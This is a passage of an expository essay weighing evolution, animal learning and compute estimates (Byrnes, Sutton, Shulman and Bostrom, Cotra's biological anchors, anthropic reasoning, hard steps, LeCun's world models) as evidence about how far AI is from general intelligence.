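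The relative sizes of language models and genomes support Patel on factual knowledge. One version of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, it takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times the capacity of the human genome. A genome couldn't hold both the instructions for a body and an encyclopedia's worth of facts. But the digit experiment shows that quite specific abilities can fit into very little space, and running or spinning a web may be among them. Evolution therefore resembles pretraining more closely for a zebra's running than for anything a person learns at school.

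### Byrnes's case for learning within a lifetime

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks evolution is the wrong model for how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he distinguishes an inner algorithm from an outer one. In a program that learns to play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm turns screen pixels into moves, and the outer algorithm edits the inner one so that it plays better. In human evolution, natural selection is the outer algorithm, and the brain runs the inner one.

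This parallel suggests that an automated search will discover AGI's learning algorithm, as evolution discovered the brain's. Byrnes instead expects people to write the algorithm. Programmers then take the place of evolution, and training the machine corresponds to what a person learns from birth onwards. A practical reason to expect people to write it is that an automated search has to let each candidate algorithm learn for a while before judging it.

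On this view, a newborn baby is more like an untrained network with a very good design than like a pretrained model. Childhood counts as training, and the hundreds of millions of years of evolution before it count as engineering. A 2026 forum post, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, also emphasises childhood. The post argues against the common contrast between a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours and self-driving cars that need enormous amounts of data, because the 30 hours only fine-tune a driver who has already had about two decades of pretraining. A researcher whose views the post discussed agreed that the contrast was unfair, but said his own point had been that nobody has built AGI yet.

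Byrnes also separates learning from instinct in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020). He describes the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a fairly uniform machine for learning patterns and choosing actions, and places evolved instincts mainly in older structures such as the brainstem. He expects the main principles of human intelligence to be much easier to understand than the nervous system of a 100-neuron worm.

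His reason is that engineers only need to reproduce what is useful. He cites a cluster of about 30 neurons in crabs and lobsters that produces a rhythm. Decades of research have not fully explained how it works, but a programmer who needs a rhythm can write one in a single line of code. Instincts are harder to copy this way, because one instinct may help in hundreds of situations that nobody has listed and do harm in hundreds of others. Byrnes believes that researchers already vaguely understand how the neocortex works, but he calls this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and admits that many neuroscientists disagree.

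Zador and Byrnes both think a human brain uses much the same basic machinery as a mouse's or a rat's. Zador concludes that AI researchers should try to match a mouse's intelligence first, because the remaining step to human intelligence may be small. Byrnes concludes that researchers can build the learning part and leave out most of the instincts. They disagree about whether general learning depends on an animal's instincts or whether those instincts are a separate set of tools for survival.

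Events since 2019 partly support Byrnes. Zador wrote that year that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since gone far beyond a four-year-old in both, without first acquiring the skills of a mouse. But they learned from text written by people with the usual human instincts, so this doesn't show that a machine could reach that level from its own experience alone.

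### Sutton's squirrel

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, wants machines to learn as animals do. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he said, "If we understood a squirrel, I think we'd be almost all the way there." He argued that animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens. Nobody shows a squirrel the correct action for each situation. Language models learn what a person would say, which he considers different from learning what will happen in the world. They also do most of their learning before anyone uses them, while a squirrel keeps learning throughout its life.

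Patel objected that people learn much by imitation. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting, which involves too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted the account but considered imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals.

Karpathy objects that squirrels are not evidence for the simple algorithm Sutton hopes for, one that could learn everything from experience, because a squirrel does not start from nothing. He thinks that much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing, and that the rest builds on something powerful that is already there. The other common example of learning from scratch is AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go by playing against itself without seeing any human games. Karpathy considers Go too simple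 and closed to settle whether such an algorithm is possible.

This is a good objection to the idea of learning everything from scratch, but it does little to weaken Sutton's point about continual learning. A squirrel may inherit its balance and its habit of burying nuts, but it has to learn where this year's nuts are. An employee likewise has to learn what a particular client likes. Sutton's big world hypothesis is that the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent in advance everything it will need.

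Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he now thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. The company's goal is a system with a trillion adjustable values that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

### Counting experience with and without the past

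Which of the digit networks is more efficient depends on what counts as training. A network with random weights needed about 20 passes through 60,000 images, or 1.2 million images, to reach 98 percent accuracy. The network with an artificial genome reached 94 percent without seeing any images, but Shuvaev and colleagues had produced that genome in 500 rounds of 10,000 images each, a total of 5 million. The network with the genome is far more efficient if only its own experience counts, but if the earlier rounds count too, it needed about four times as many images and was slightly less accurate.

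A simulated cheetah that started from random weights found an effective way to move forwards after about 3,000 attempts. Each attempt in this simulation normally lasts 50 seconds, so this took about 42 hours of practice.

| Learner | Skill | Own experience | Earlier optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | Reading digits | 1.2 million images | None |
| Network with artificial genome | Reading digits | None | 5 million images |
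| Simulated cheetah, random weights | Moving forwards | About 42 hours | None |
| Colt | Walking | A few hours | Evolution |
| Teenager | Driving | About 30 hours | Childhood and evolution |

The colt learns roughly ten times as fast as the simulated cheetah if evolution isn't counted as part of its training, but far more slowly if it is, because Zador estimates that evolution has tested quadrillions of animals. Counting earlier training also changes the comparison for pretrained models. CLIP seems to learn faster than the honeybees in the maze because it needs no examples of a new category, but not if its 400 million training images are counted.

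Ignoring evolution when counting the colt's training gives the colt credit for learning what it inherited. Counting every animal that ever lived overstates the training behind its walking, because selection acted on many other traits and only a little information passes through the genome. Assuming that the machines start with nothing is also too generous to them, because engineers spent decades finding network designs and training methods that work.

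Several networks can also share the training that went into the artificial genome. Once the genome has produced five digit-recognition networks, the total number of images used is lower than if each network had started from random weights. Developers can also copy a trained model's weights exactly, without compressing them into a genome. Sutton pointed out that every child has to learn about the world again, while a digital agent could start with what another had learned.

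A comparison must include evolution and pretraining if its purpose is to measure everything needed to produce a skill from nothing. Comparing how well two systems learn requires a task that neither system's past prepared it for, and similar experience for both. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* notes that their experience is rarely similar, because most artificial networks have no body and passively receive their data. Driving is a better test of human learning than walking is of a colt's, because humans did not evolve to drive, though a teenager still brings good eyesight and years of experience with moving objects.

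Some of the gap between people and machines probably remains however one reasonably counts it. Patel doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in training over the past few years, and thinks they have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a summary of his argument, he also rejects the idea that evolution explains the gap. The genome's small size somewhat supports his view for skills like driving, but much less for skills like walking.

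The innate behaviour of insects is poor evidence that machines lack some special ability to learn quickly. A fly's escape turn is mostly or entirely innate, so a machine that can't match it lacks something that evolution developed over a long time and that engineers might supply through training or design. What an animal learns about its own surroundings, such as a bee's route home, is better evidence, because evolution can't have supplied it.

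## The computation evolution used, as an upper limit for AI

If evolution counts as part of an animal's training, we should be able to estimate how much computation that training took. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it with no more computation than evolution used. Moravec's comparison with birds and aircraft was meant to show that machine intelligence is possible. An estimate in FLOP would also put an upper limit on the computation needed to achieve it.

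The philosopher David Chalmers gave a version of the argument from precedent in 2010, and Shulman and Bostrom noticed that it could mean two things. In the four-step version, which they call the argument from problem difficulty, engineers can use any method, whereas in the argument from evolutionary algorithms they must use an evolutionary algorithm. This is a program that generates many candidate designs, tests them, and makes varied copies of the best ones. According to this second argument, computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the relevant selection that led to people.

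The argument from evolutionary algorithms is easier to check because its main premise is about quantities.

### Replaying a billion years in one

The expensive part of an evolutionary algorithm is usually the test. To find out how intelligent a simulated animal is, a program would plausibly have to simulate its brain as it grows and learns. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons instead of animals:

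1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, they would have 10^24 between them. This is generous, because most small insects may have only a few thousand.
2. Other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, might raise the total tenfold, to 10^25. People made almost no difference for most of their history. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10 million of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in total.
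3. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To replay a billion years in one year, a computer has to run a billion times faster than life, which is equivalent to simulating 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 neurons in real time.
4. Multiplying 10^34 by the cost of simulating one neuron gives the speed the computer needs.

The table shows the last step for each level of detail in the paper. The final column gives the total computation, which is the speed multiplied by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year.

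| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons lumped together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley with many compartments per cell | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

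The paper gives the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. Its inputs produce the upper figure, but the lowest figure they give is 10^34 FLOP/s, a thousand times the paper's lower figure.

The difference affects Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that even a century of progress would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century of that trend would multiply computing power by about 10^15, bringing the supercomputer to 10^31 FLOP/s. That would be just about enough by their own lower figure, but computers would still be a thousand times too slow by the corrected one.

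An engineer would not have to repeat evolution's inefficiencies. Computers run on electricity, so nobody needs to evolve the molecules that give cells their energy, a process that may have taken up much of the selection in Earth's history. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. A programmer could avoid both problems and could give candidates gradually harder intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom thought such savings could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they could not say whether that meant 5, 10 or 25. The argument might need a reduction of as many as 30 orders of magnitude, and they doubted that it could succeed. They relied instead on the argument from problem difficulty, which gives no numerical estimate to check.

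### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra used a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which presents the forecasting model that Shor's bee study was meant to test. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Because she was uncertain, she took six quantities from biology, called anchors, and gave each one a weight. The largest quantity is the evolution anchor, an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems did from the first neurons to modern humans.

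Her calculation used worms instead of insects. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, give its inputs as 10^16 seconds of evolution, an average population of 10^21 animals, and 10^4 FLOP/s for the average animal, about what a nematode worm's brain does. The product is

10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP.

A billion years is closer to 3 × 10^16 seconds, so more precise rounding gives 3 × 10^41. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) puts the anchor at 10^45, but *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes a passage from Cotra's report that gives 10^41.

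Cotra's figure is about the same as the lowest total in the table above, although she counted different animals. The agreement depends on assuming only about 33 FLOP/s for each of a nematode's 302 neurons. At the 1,000 FLOP/s of the very simple neuron model, the nematodes she counted would need 3 × 10^42 FLOP, and with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons about 4 × 10^45. Her estimate is meant as an upper limit, but it assumes that fairly little of a neuron's detail matters.

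Three of the other anchors assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a human brain. They differ in the horizon, Cotra's term for how long the network must act before its trainers can tell how well it did. Training with a longer horizon takes more computation because the network must run longer for each piece of feedback.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median estimate (FLOP) |
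|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a person's brain does in a lifetime, with adjustments | 10^27 to 10^28 |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about 32 seconds | 10^31 |
| Genome | As many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about a year | 10^38 |
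| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems in a billion years | 10^41 |

Cotra relied mainly on the three network anchors and gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 percent. According to Epoch AI's summary, she gave another 10 percent to the possibility that all six anchors were too low. So she didn't treat the evolution anchor as a firm upper limit.

### What the estimate leaves out

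A program that replays evolution has to simulate animals' surroundings as well as their brains, including the weather, plants and other animals, because neurons respond to what an animal senses. Sempere objected that Cotra's figure includes none of these surroundings. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, made a similar criticism and added that the program would need simulated bodies to connect the brains to their world. She thought this could take up a significant share of the total computation, but did not estimate how much.

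Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much computation evolution used. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to make one and gave up after about 20 hours. They looked for the simplest world in which natural selection could produce intelligence, but realised that any answer would be a guess about what might be enough, not a measurement of what evolution used. The published figures depend almost entirely on how much detail the simulation is required to have. One critic estimated that simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10^60 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that copying nature as closely as possible is the best way to evolve intelligence, and suggested that a simple artificial world designed to reward reasoning could work better. A commenter on the forum version of Sempere's post thought that neither side had argued the point in enough detail to settle it.

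Giving evolved programs robot bodies would remove the need to simulate a world, but robots move in real time. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that repeating evolution's important developments this way might take millions of years.

An estimate from energy has the advantage of covering the environment and the brains together. Ege Erdil estimated 10^45 FLOP from the energy that Earth receives from the sun and the least energy that physics allows a computation to use. Ahuja and Schmidt considered that too high, because living things compute far less efficiently than the physical limit. Using the efficiency of the human brain, they got 6 × 10^40. Their figure implies that less than a millionth of the sun's energy reaching Earth went into computation. Earth receives about 5 × 10^33 joules in a billion years, and a brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, so the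 total would be almost 3 × 10^47 if all of that energy went into computation. Such a small share is believable, since plants capture only a small part of the sunlight and neurons use only a small part of what animals eat. But the result depends on guesses about those shares, so it does little to confirm Cotra's estimate.

Other considerations lower the estimate. Cotra pointed out that the number of animals alive at a time depends on how many their surroundings can feed, not on how many a search for intelligence needs. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thought evolutionary algorithms were so inefficient that the anchor deserved a weight of only 3 percent. These are good reasons to expect engineers to need less computation than evolution did, but how much less is unknown, and so is the amount of computation the estimate leaves out, so the two can't be assumed to cancel out. Replaying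 evolution could easily take a million times more or less than 10^41 FLOP.

### The anchor and actual training runs

Current training runs are far below the evolution anchor. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and Alexander cites figures from Epoch AI that training computation grows 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would reach about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. Public estimates for the largest models of 2025 are between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, although companies rarely publish the numbers. The evolution anchor is at least a hundred trillion times higher. Training runs would take more than 25 years to reach it at the same growth rate, and spending can't keep growing that fast for so long.

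Better methods also reduce the computation required. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, Cotra assumed that such methods could eventually reduce the evolution anchor to 0.001 percent of its 2020 level, or 10^36 FLOP. That is still at least a billion times the computation used in the largest training runs.

Language models can already do a great deal of what people do with their minds, and engineers built them without repeating evolution's computation. This doesn't show that engineers are vastly more efficient than evolution, because the models learn from human text, and the computation counted for training leaves out what evolution used to produce the brains that wrote it. The size of the training runs shows only how much computation engineers need when they build on evolution's results rather than start from nothing.

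### Yudkowsky's objection and the forecast's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach. He wrote the institute's 2021 critique that opens with an imaginary Moravec, and he thought Cotra was repeating Moravec's mistake in a more elaborate form. In his view, brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost useless for estimating the amount the other needs. He illustrated this with a deliberately silly forecast that AI will match people as soon as engineers can supply a computer with the 20 watts a brain uses.

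Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods that would make any calculation from current ones irrelevant. If existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, he reasoned, someone would probably find a better one first. When he compared machines with biology, he put the right anchor for training somewhere between a human childhood and evolution, which on Cotra's figures is a range of 10^27 to 10^41 FLOP. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, explains that Yudkowsky saw evolution as blind chance that eventually finds something good, and childhood as an intelligent system getting as much as possible out of its experience. Yudkowsky expected new methods to move AI from evolution towards childhood.

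Later estimates have put transformative AI earlier than the forecast did. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that her 2020 model had given transformative AI a probability of about 15 percent by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. By 2022 she had moved her own median to about 2040. Alexander considers dates in the 2050s no longer plausible and says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

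He attributes most of the error to the growth rate of effective compute, which has nothing to do with biology. Effective compute is the computation available for training, adjusted for improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Cotra's model and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson put this growth at about 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate was 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by about 600 and the second by about 140,000. The largest mistake was about better algorithms. Cotra had expected them to improve efficiency by about 30 percent a year, but the actual figure was about 200 percent. She had based her estimate mainly on one study of image classifiers and had warned that she had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. With the measured growth rates, Davidson's version gives 2030 instead of 2043.

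The evolution anchor had little effect on the forecast. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same result. He concludes that Cotra's method worked fairly well apart from the growth rate. Progress has been smooth and measurable, and the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, but he was right that the forecast of 2050 was too late.

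*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes the first part of this verdict. It argues that estimating how much computation AI needs is the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Later forecasters who built on her work, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, kept the growth curves but replaced the biological anchors with their own estimates. The paper's view seems to fit the evidence so far better. Growth rates can be measured and corrected with data since 2020, but none of the anchors can be confirmed until someone builds a transformative AI and reports how much computation it took. At 10.7-fold growth a year from GPT-3, the largest runs of 2026 would be equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is more than the lifetime anchor but about a hundredth of the short-horizon one, so only the lowest of the six anchors has been tested.

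### Why our own existence is weak evidence

All these estimates count the computation on one planet where intelligence evolved. If intelligence evolves on almost every planet with life, replaying Earth's history once should be enough. If it evolves on one such planet in a thousand, an engineer would expect to need about a thousand replays, which raises an estimate of 10^41 FLOP to 10^44. If it evolves on one in 10^1000, Shulman and Bostrom's example of extreme difficulty, the estimate is too large to be a useful limit.

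Looking at Earth can't directly show which of these is true, because of the observation selection effect. The slides of Shulman's talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compare intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on our planet, so its presence here is evidence that it isn't that hard. But we would find intelligence here however hard it was to evolve.

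Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading approaches with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, someone creates ten people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, there are a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of these rooms and then learn that its number is between 1 and 10.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of a group of observers, called the reference class. Here the reference class is everyone in the rooms. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Everyone is in rooms 1 to 10 if the coin landed heads, but only 1 percent are if it landed tails, so learning that you are in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

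Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so it starts out 100 times as likely. Learning your room number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two end up equally likely.

The two assumptions give very different answers about how hard intelligence is to evolve. If the reference class for SSA is all evolved intelligent beings, our existence is no evidence either way, because every member of that class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. SIA favours the hypothesis with more beings like us. If intelligence is 10^1000 times as common when it is easy to evolve, SIA multiplies the odds of easy evolution by 10^1000. Even if other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted SIA should bet ten billion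 dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

The argument from precedent thus survives under SIA, but with almost no evidence from biology. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Its defenders accept such results. Anyone who finds them too strange has to base the argument on details of Earth's history that observers would not necessarily find.

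### What octopuses and crows can rule out

Convergent evolution provides some of those details. An observer has to come from a line of ancestors that became intelligent, but nothing requires other lines on the same planet to become fairly intelligent too. The tiny wormlike ancestor that people share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed memory, visual communication and the use of tools. People and crows last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago, and without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

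Under SSA, this is evidence against a very improbable step between the first nervous systems and the intelligence of a crow. If such a step existed, evolution should have taken it only in our own line. This narrows the range of possible obstacles, and the ones it excludes are relevant to AI because engineers building a mind are more likely to struggle with the design of brains than with the origin of cells.

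One gap in the evidence is that the intelligent lineages are not fully independent. Octopuses, crows and people all inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and possibly also some inconspicuous feature that made brains easy to enlarge. Eyes show how this could happen. They evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins and some control genes that a common ancestor already had. If evolving the shared feature took extraordinary luck, every intelligent lineage on Earth would have benefited from it, and counting lineages would not reveal that luck.

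Different lineages may also have benefited from the same lucky event much later. Large-brained birds and mammals became common only after the extinction 66 million years ago, so crows, elephants and humans may all owe their intelligence to the same asteroid. This objection is weaker for octopuses, which lived in the sea and had a very different history.

The brain of a crow or an octopus might also work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to chess programs, which beat people at chess but can't easily be adapted to other tasks. If an animal's brain is limited in this way, we can learn little from its evolution about how hard it was for human intelligence to evolve.

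No other species on Earth has reached human-level intelligence, so we can't use convergent evolution to judge how hard the last step to it was. Our being the only one doesn't show that the step was hard, because the first species to develop technology takes over the niche for such animals and may drive its nearest rivals extinct, as our species probably did with other humans. Most civilisations would then find themselves alone on their planets even if the last step was easy.

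### Hard steps

The timing of evolution is also evidence about how likely intelligence is to evolve. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, until the sun's growing heat evaporates the oceans. The physicist Brandon Carter thought it suspicious that intelligence took roughly as long to evolve as the planet stays habitable. Biology has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star, so the typical time for intelligence to evolve could have been far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, we would probably have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably far longer, and that most planets like Earth never produce intelligence.

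His model divides the route to intelligence into steps that have to occur in order. A hard step is one that would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. Robin Hanson illustrated one consequence with locks. Suppose people have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear only about those who succeed. The expected times for the locks are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In one successful attempt, the times might be 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The three hard locks took about equally long, although one is a hundred times harder than another, because anyone who took much longer on them ran out of time. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how hard a step was from how long it took on Earth. This is a much more general problem for Moravec's and Brooks's use of evolutionary time than any error in their dates.

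The number of hard steps is easier to estimate than their difficulty. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*. Among planets that produce intelligence at some point in a habitable period *T*, the share that do so by time *t* is therefore

(*t*/*T*)^*n*.

On Earth, *t*/*T* is about 0.8. The table shows how unusual our planet would be with different numbers of hard steps.

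| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that succeed as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

With a hundred hard steps, intelligence would almost always arrive just before the planet became uninhabitable. Shulman's slides give a plausible range of 0 to 7 steps. Hard steps also tend to be spread fairly evenly over the available time, so two are very unlikely to fall within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and even one would be something of a coincidence. Shulman concluded from this that if most of the difficulty lay early in evolution, engineers might get little warning between an AI as capable as a chimpanzee and one as capable as a person.

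The model assumes that each step has a constant chance of happening once the earlier ones are complete. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, questioned this and suggested that there may be no hard steps at all. Biologists usually identify candidate hard steps by looking for developments that seem to have happened only once, such as the origin of complex cells. But such a development could have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out, or the first lineage to achieve it could have kept others from doing so, as humans may have done with technology.

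Mills and colleagues also offer an explanation for the late arrival of people that doesn't depend on luck. On their account, a shortage of oxygen delayed complex animals, and intelligence then evolved about as soon as conditions allowed, at a pace set by slow changes in the planet. The coincidence that troubled Carter would then not be evidence that intelligence is improbable. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with one planet, and it leaves open how likely the last few steps were once there was enough oxygen. If part of the billion years was a wait for better conditions, estimates of evolution's computation would also be lower, because a simulation can start with enough oxygen.

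## Whether general intelligence needs animal skills

Estimates of evolution's computation are meant to measure the work it takes to produce intelligence. Many researchers draw a simpler lesson from animals, arguing that general intelligence must be far off because a machine that can't perceive and move as well as an animal lacks most of what general intelligence requires. This argument depends on the premise that animal skills make up most of those requirements, and recent progress in abstract work is a test of that premise.

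### The embodied Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether a person conversing with it in writing could tell it from a human. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) proposed an embodied Turing test based on animals. A robot or simulated animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the living animal's. Each species has its own test, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Engineers would start with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates, using recordings of real animals as the standard.

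Zador and colleagues think that the circuits animals use for sensing and moving already contain the basic ingredients of intelligence, such as flexibility and the ability to generalise from a few observations. They cite Moravec's view that reasoning is a recent trick supported by much older knowledge. From this they conclude that matching animals' perception and movement is "the bulk of the work" in building general AI, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be much smaller. They also expect that a system that matched one species might be fairly easy to adapt to others, because animals evolve new physical skills quickly.

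The virtual flies are a problem for this argument. They walk and fly much like real flies, so they pass a small part of the fly's test, but the ordinary networks that control them show no sign of general flexibility. Zador and colleagues could reasonably answer that following a given path is the easy part, and that a real fly also has to decide when to feed, flee or court. But then the argument depends more on flexibility than on movement, and researchers can test for flexibility without giving a machine a body.

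The test also penalises machines for working differently from animals. An artificial beaver that built a sound dam by a method no beaver uses would fail. This criterion makes sense for neuroscientists who want to understand beavers, but it is a poor measure of how capable a machine is.

### Three gaps and an omelette

Zador and a largely different group of researchers update the case in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which they redrafted in October 2026. They acknowledge that language models can write working software and solve open problems in mathematics, but identify three gaps that they expect scaling alone will not close.

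The first gap is in handling the physical world. AI can pass the bar exam but "cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes", and no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. To do physical work, a machine must continuously control its movements using noisy, incomplete information and handle objects it has never seen, with no chance to start again after a mistake. *NeuroAI and Beyond* also suggests that a lack of physical experience affects what words mean to a model. A child has spent months picking things up before learning the word "heavy", while a language model learns the word only from its use in text.

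The second gap is learning after deployment. Doctors keep learning from their patients, but developers usually freeze a model's weights when training ends. A program that reads medical scans can become less accurate at a hospital with different scanners, and it can't correct itself. Models can look things up or keep long notes, but *NeuroAI and Beyond* treats these as workarounds because they don't change the model's long-term knowledge.

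The third gap is in efficiency. Training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A human brain runs on 20 watts, or about 175 kilowatt-hours a year, so the same electricity could run about 3,600 brains for 80 years each. This comparison leaves out the energy that evolution used and the fact that developers can copy a trained model.

These gaps bear on general intelligence in different ways. High energy use makes a system expensive to run but doesn't make it less intelligent. Making an omelette is a good test of a household robot, but it isn't an animal skill, because no animal except a human can do it. A dog or a crow would fail because it has no hands, and nobody would conclude much about its intelligence from that. The second gap is the most serious for general intelligence, since many office jobs also require learning from months of experience. But a machine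 could close this gap in learning without touching anything.

An earlier report from the same workshop, also called *NeuroAI and Beyond*, goes further and hypothesises that general intelligence requires a body, real or simulated. It leaves open whether a body is enough. Its main evidence is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. But those agents are also all alive and made mostly of water, so we can't tell from them which shared feature matters. The report also allows that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, but it gives no test for distinguishing this from actual general intelligence.

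### LeCun's house cat

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said at a Paris conference in July 2026 that machines cannot yet do what a ten-year-old can, "or even what a cat can do" (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*). He blames the industry's reliance on language models. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he called the expectation that these models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". In September he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that they are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026).

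LeCun explained why in an interview with Manyika, *Learning Abstractions* (2026). An intelligent agent needs a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. The agent can then search for a series of actions that leads to its goal, even in a situation it has never met. LeCun thinks that training on text doesn't produce such a model. Predicting the next word works because the number of possible words is limited, so a program can give each one a probability, but nobody can do this for every possible next frame of a video.

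LeCun's alternative, JEPA, predicts an abstract description of what will happen and ignores details that nobody could predict. If someone drops a bottle, JEPA should predict that it will fall and perhaps splash, but not where each droplet will land.

He also argues that text contains too little experience of the world. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives his figures. All the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read, and a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes. If the child is awake for 12 hours a day, four years contain 6.3 × 10^7 seconds of seeing, so the rate is about 1.6 megabytes a second. Vision therefore supplies data very quickly, but the comparison doesn't measure how much a learner gains from each byte, since most of what a child sees in one second is the same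 as in the second before.

LeCun's other views weaken the comparison with cats. He holds that human intelligence is a set of specialised skills that helped our species survive, not a general ability, and he points out that a $30 gadget can beat a person at chess. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he co-wrote, defends this view at length. If he is right, a machine could lack a cat's skills and still have most of a mathematician's. Its failure to match a cat would then be weak evidence of how far it is from human intelligence.

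His claim also covers only pure language models. He notes that some systems use a language model to produce many candidate answers and a second network to choose among them. He calls this a primitive form of search and says such systems are no longer pure language models. So he could be right that pure language models will never reach human level, even if systems built around them do. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, and he has a commercial interest in how they do so, because his company, AMI Labs, has raised about $1 billion to build world models.

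### Brooks on touch

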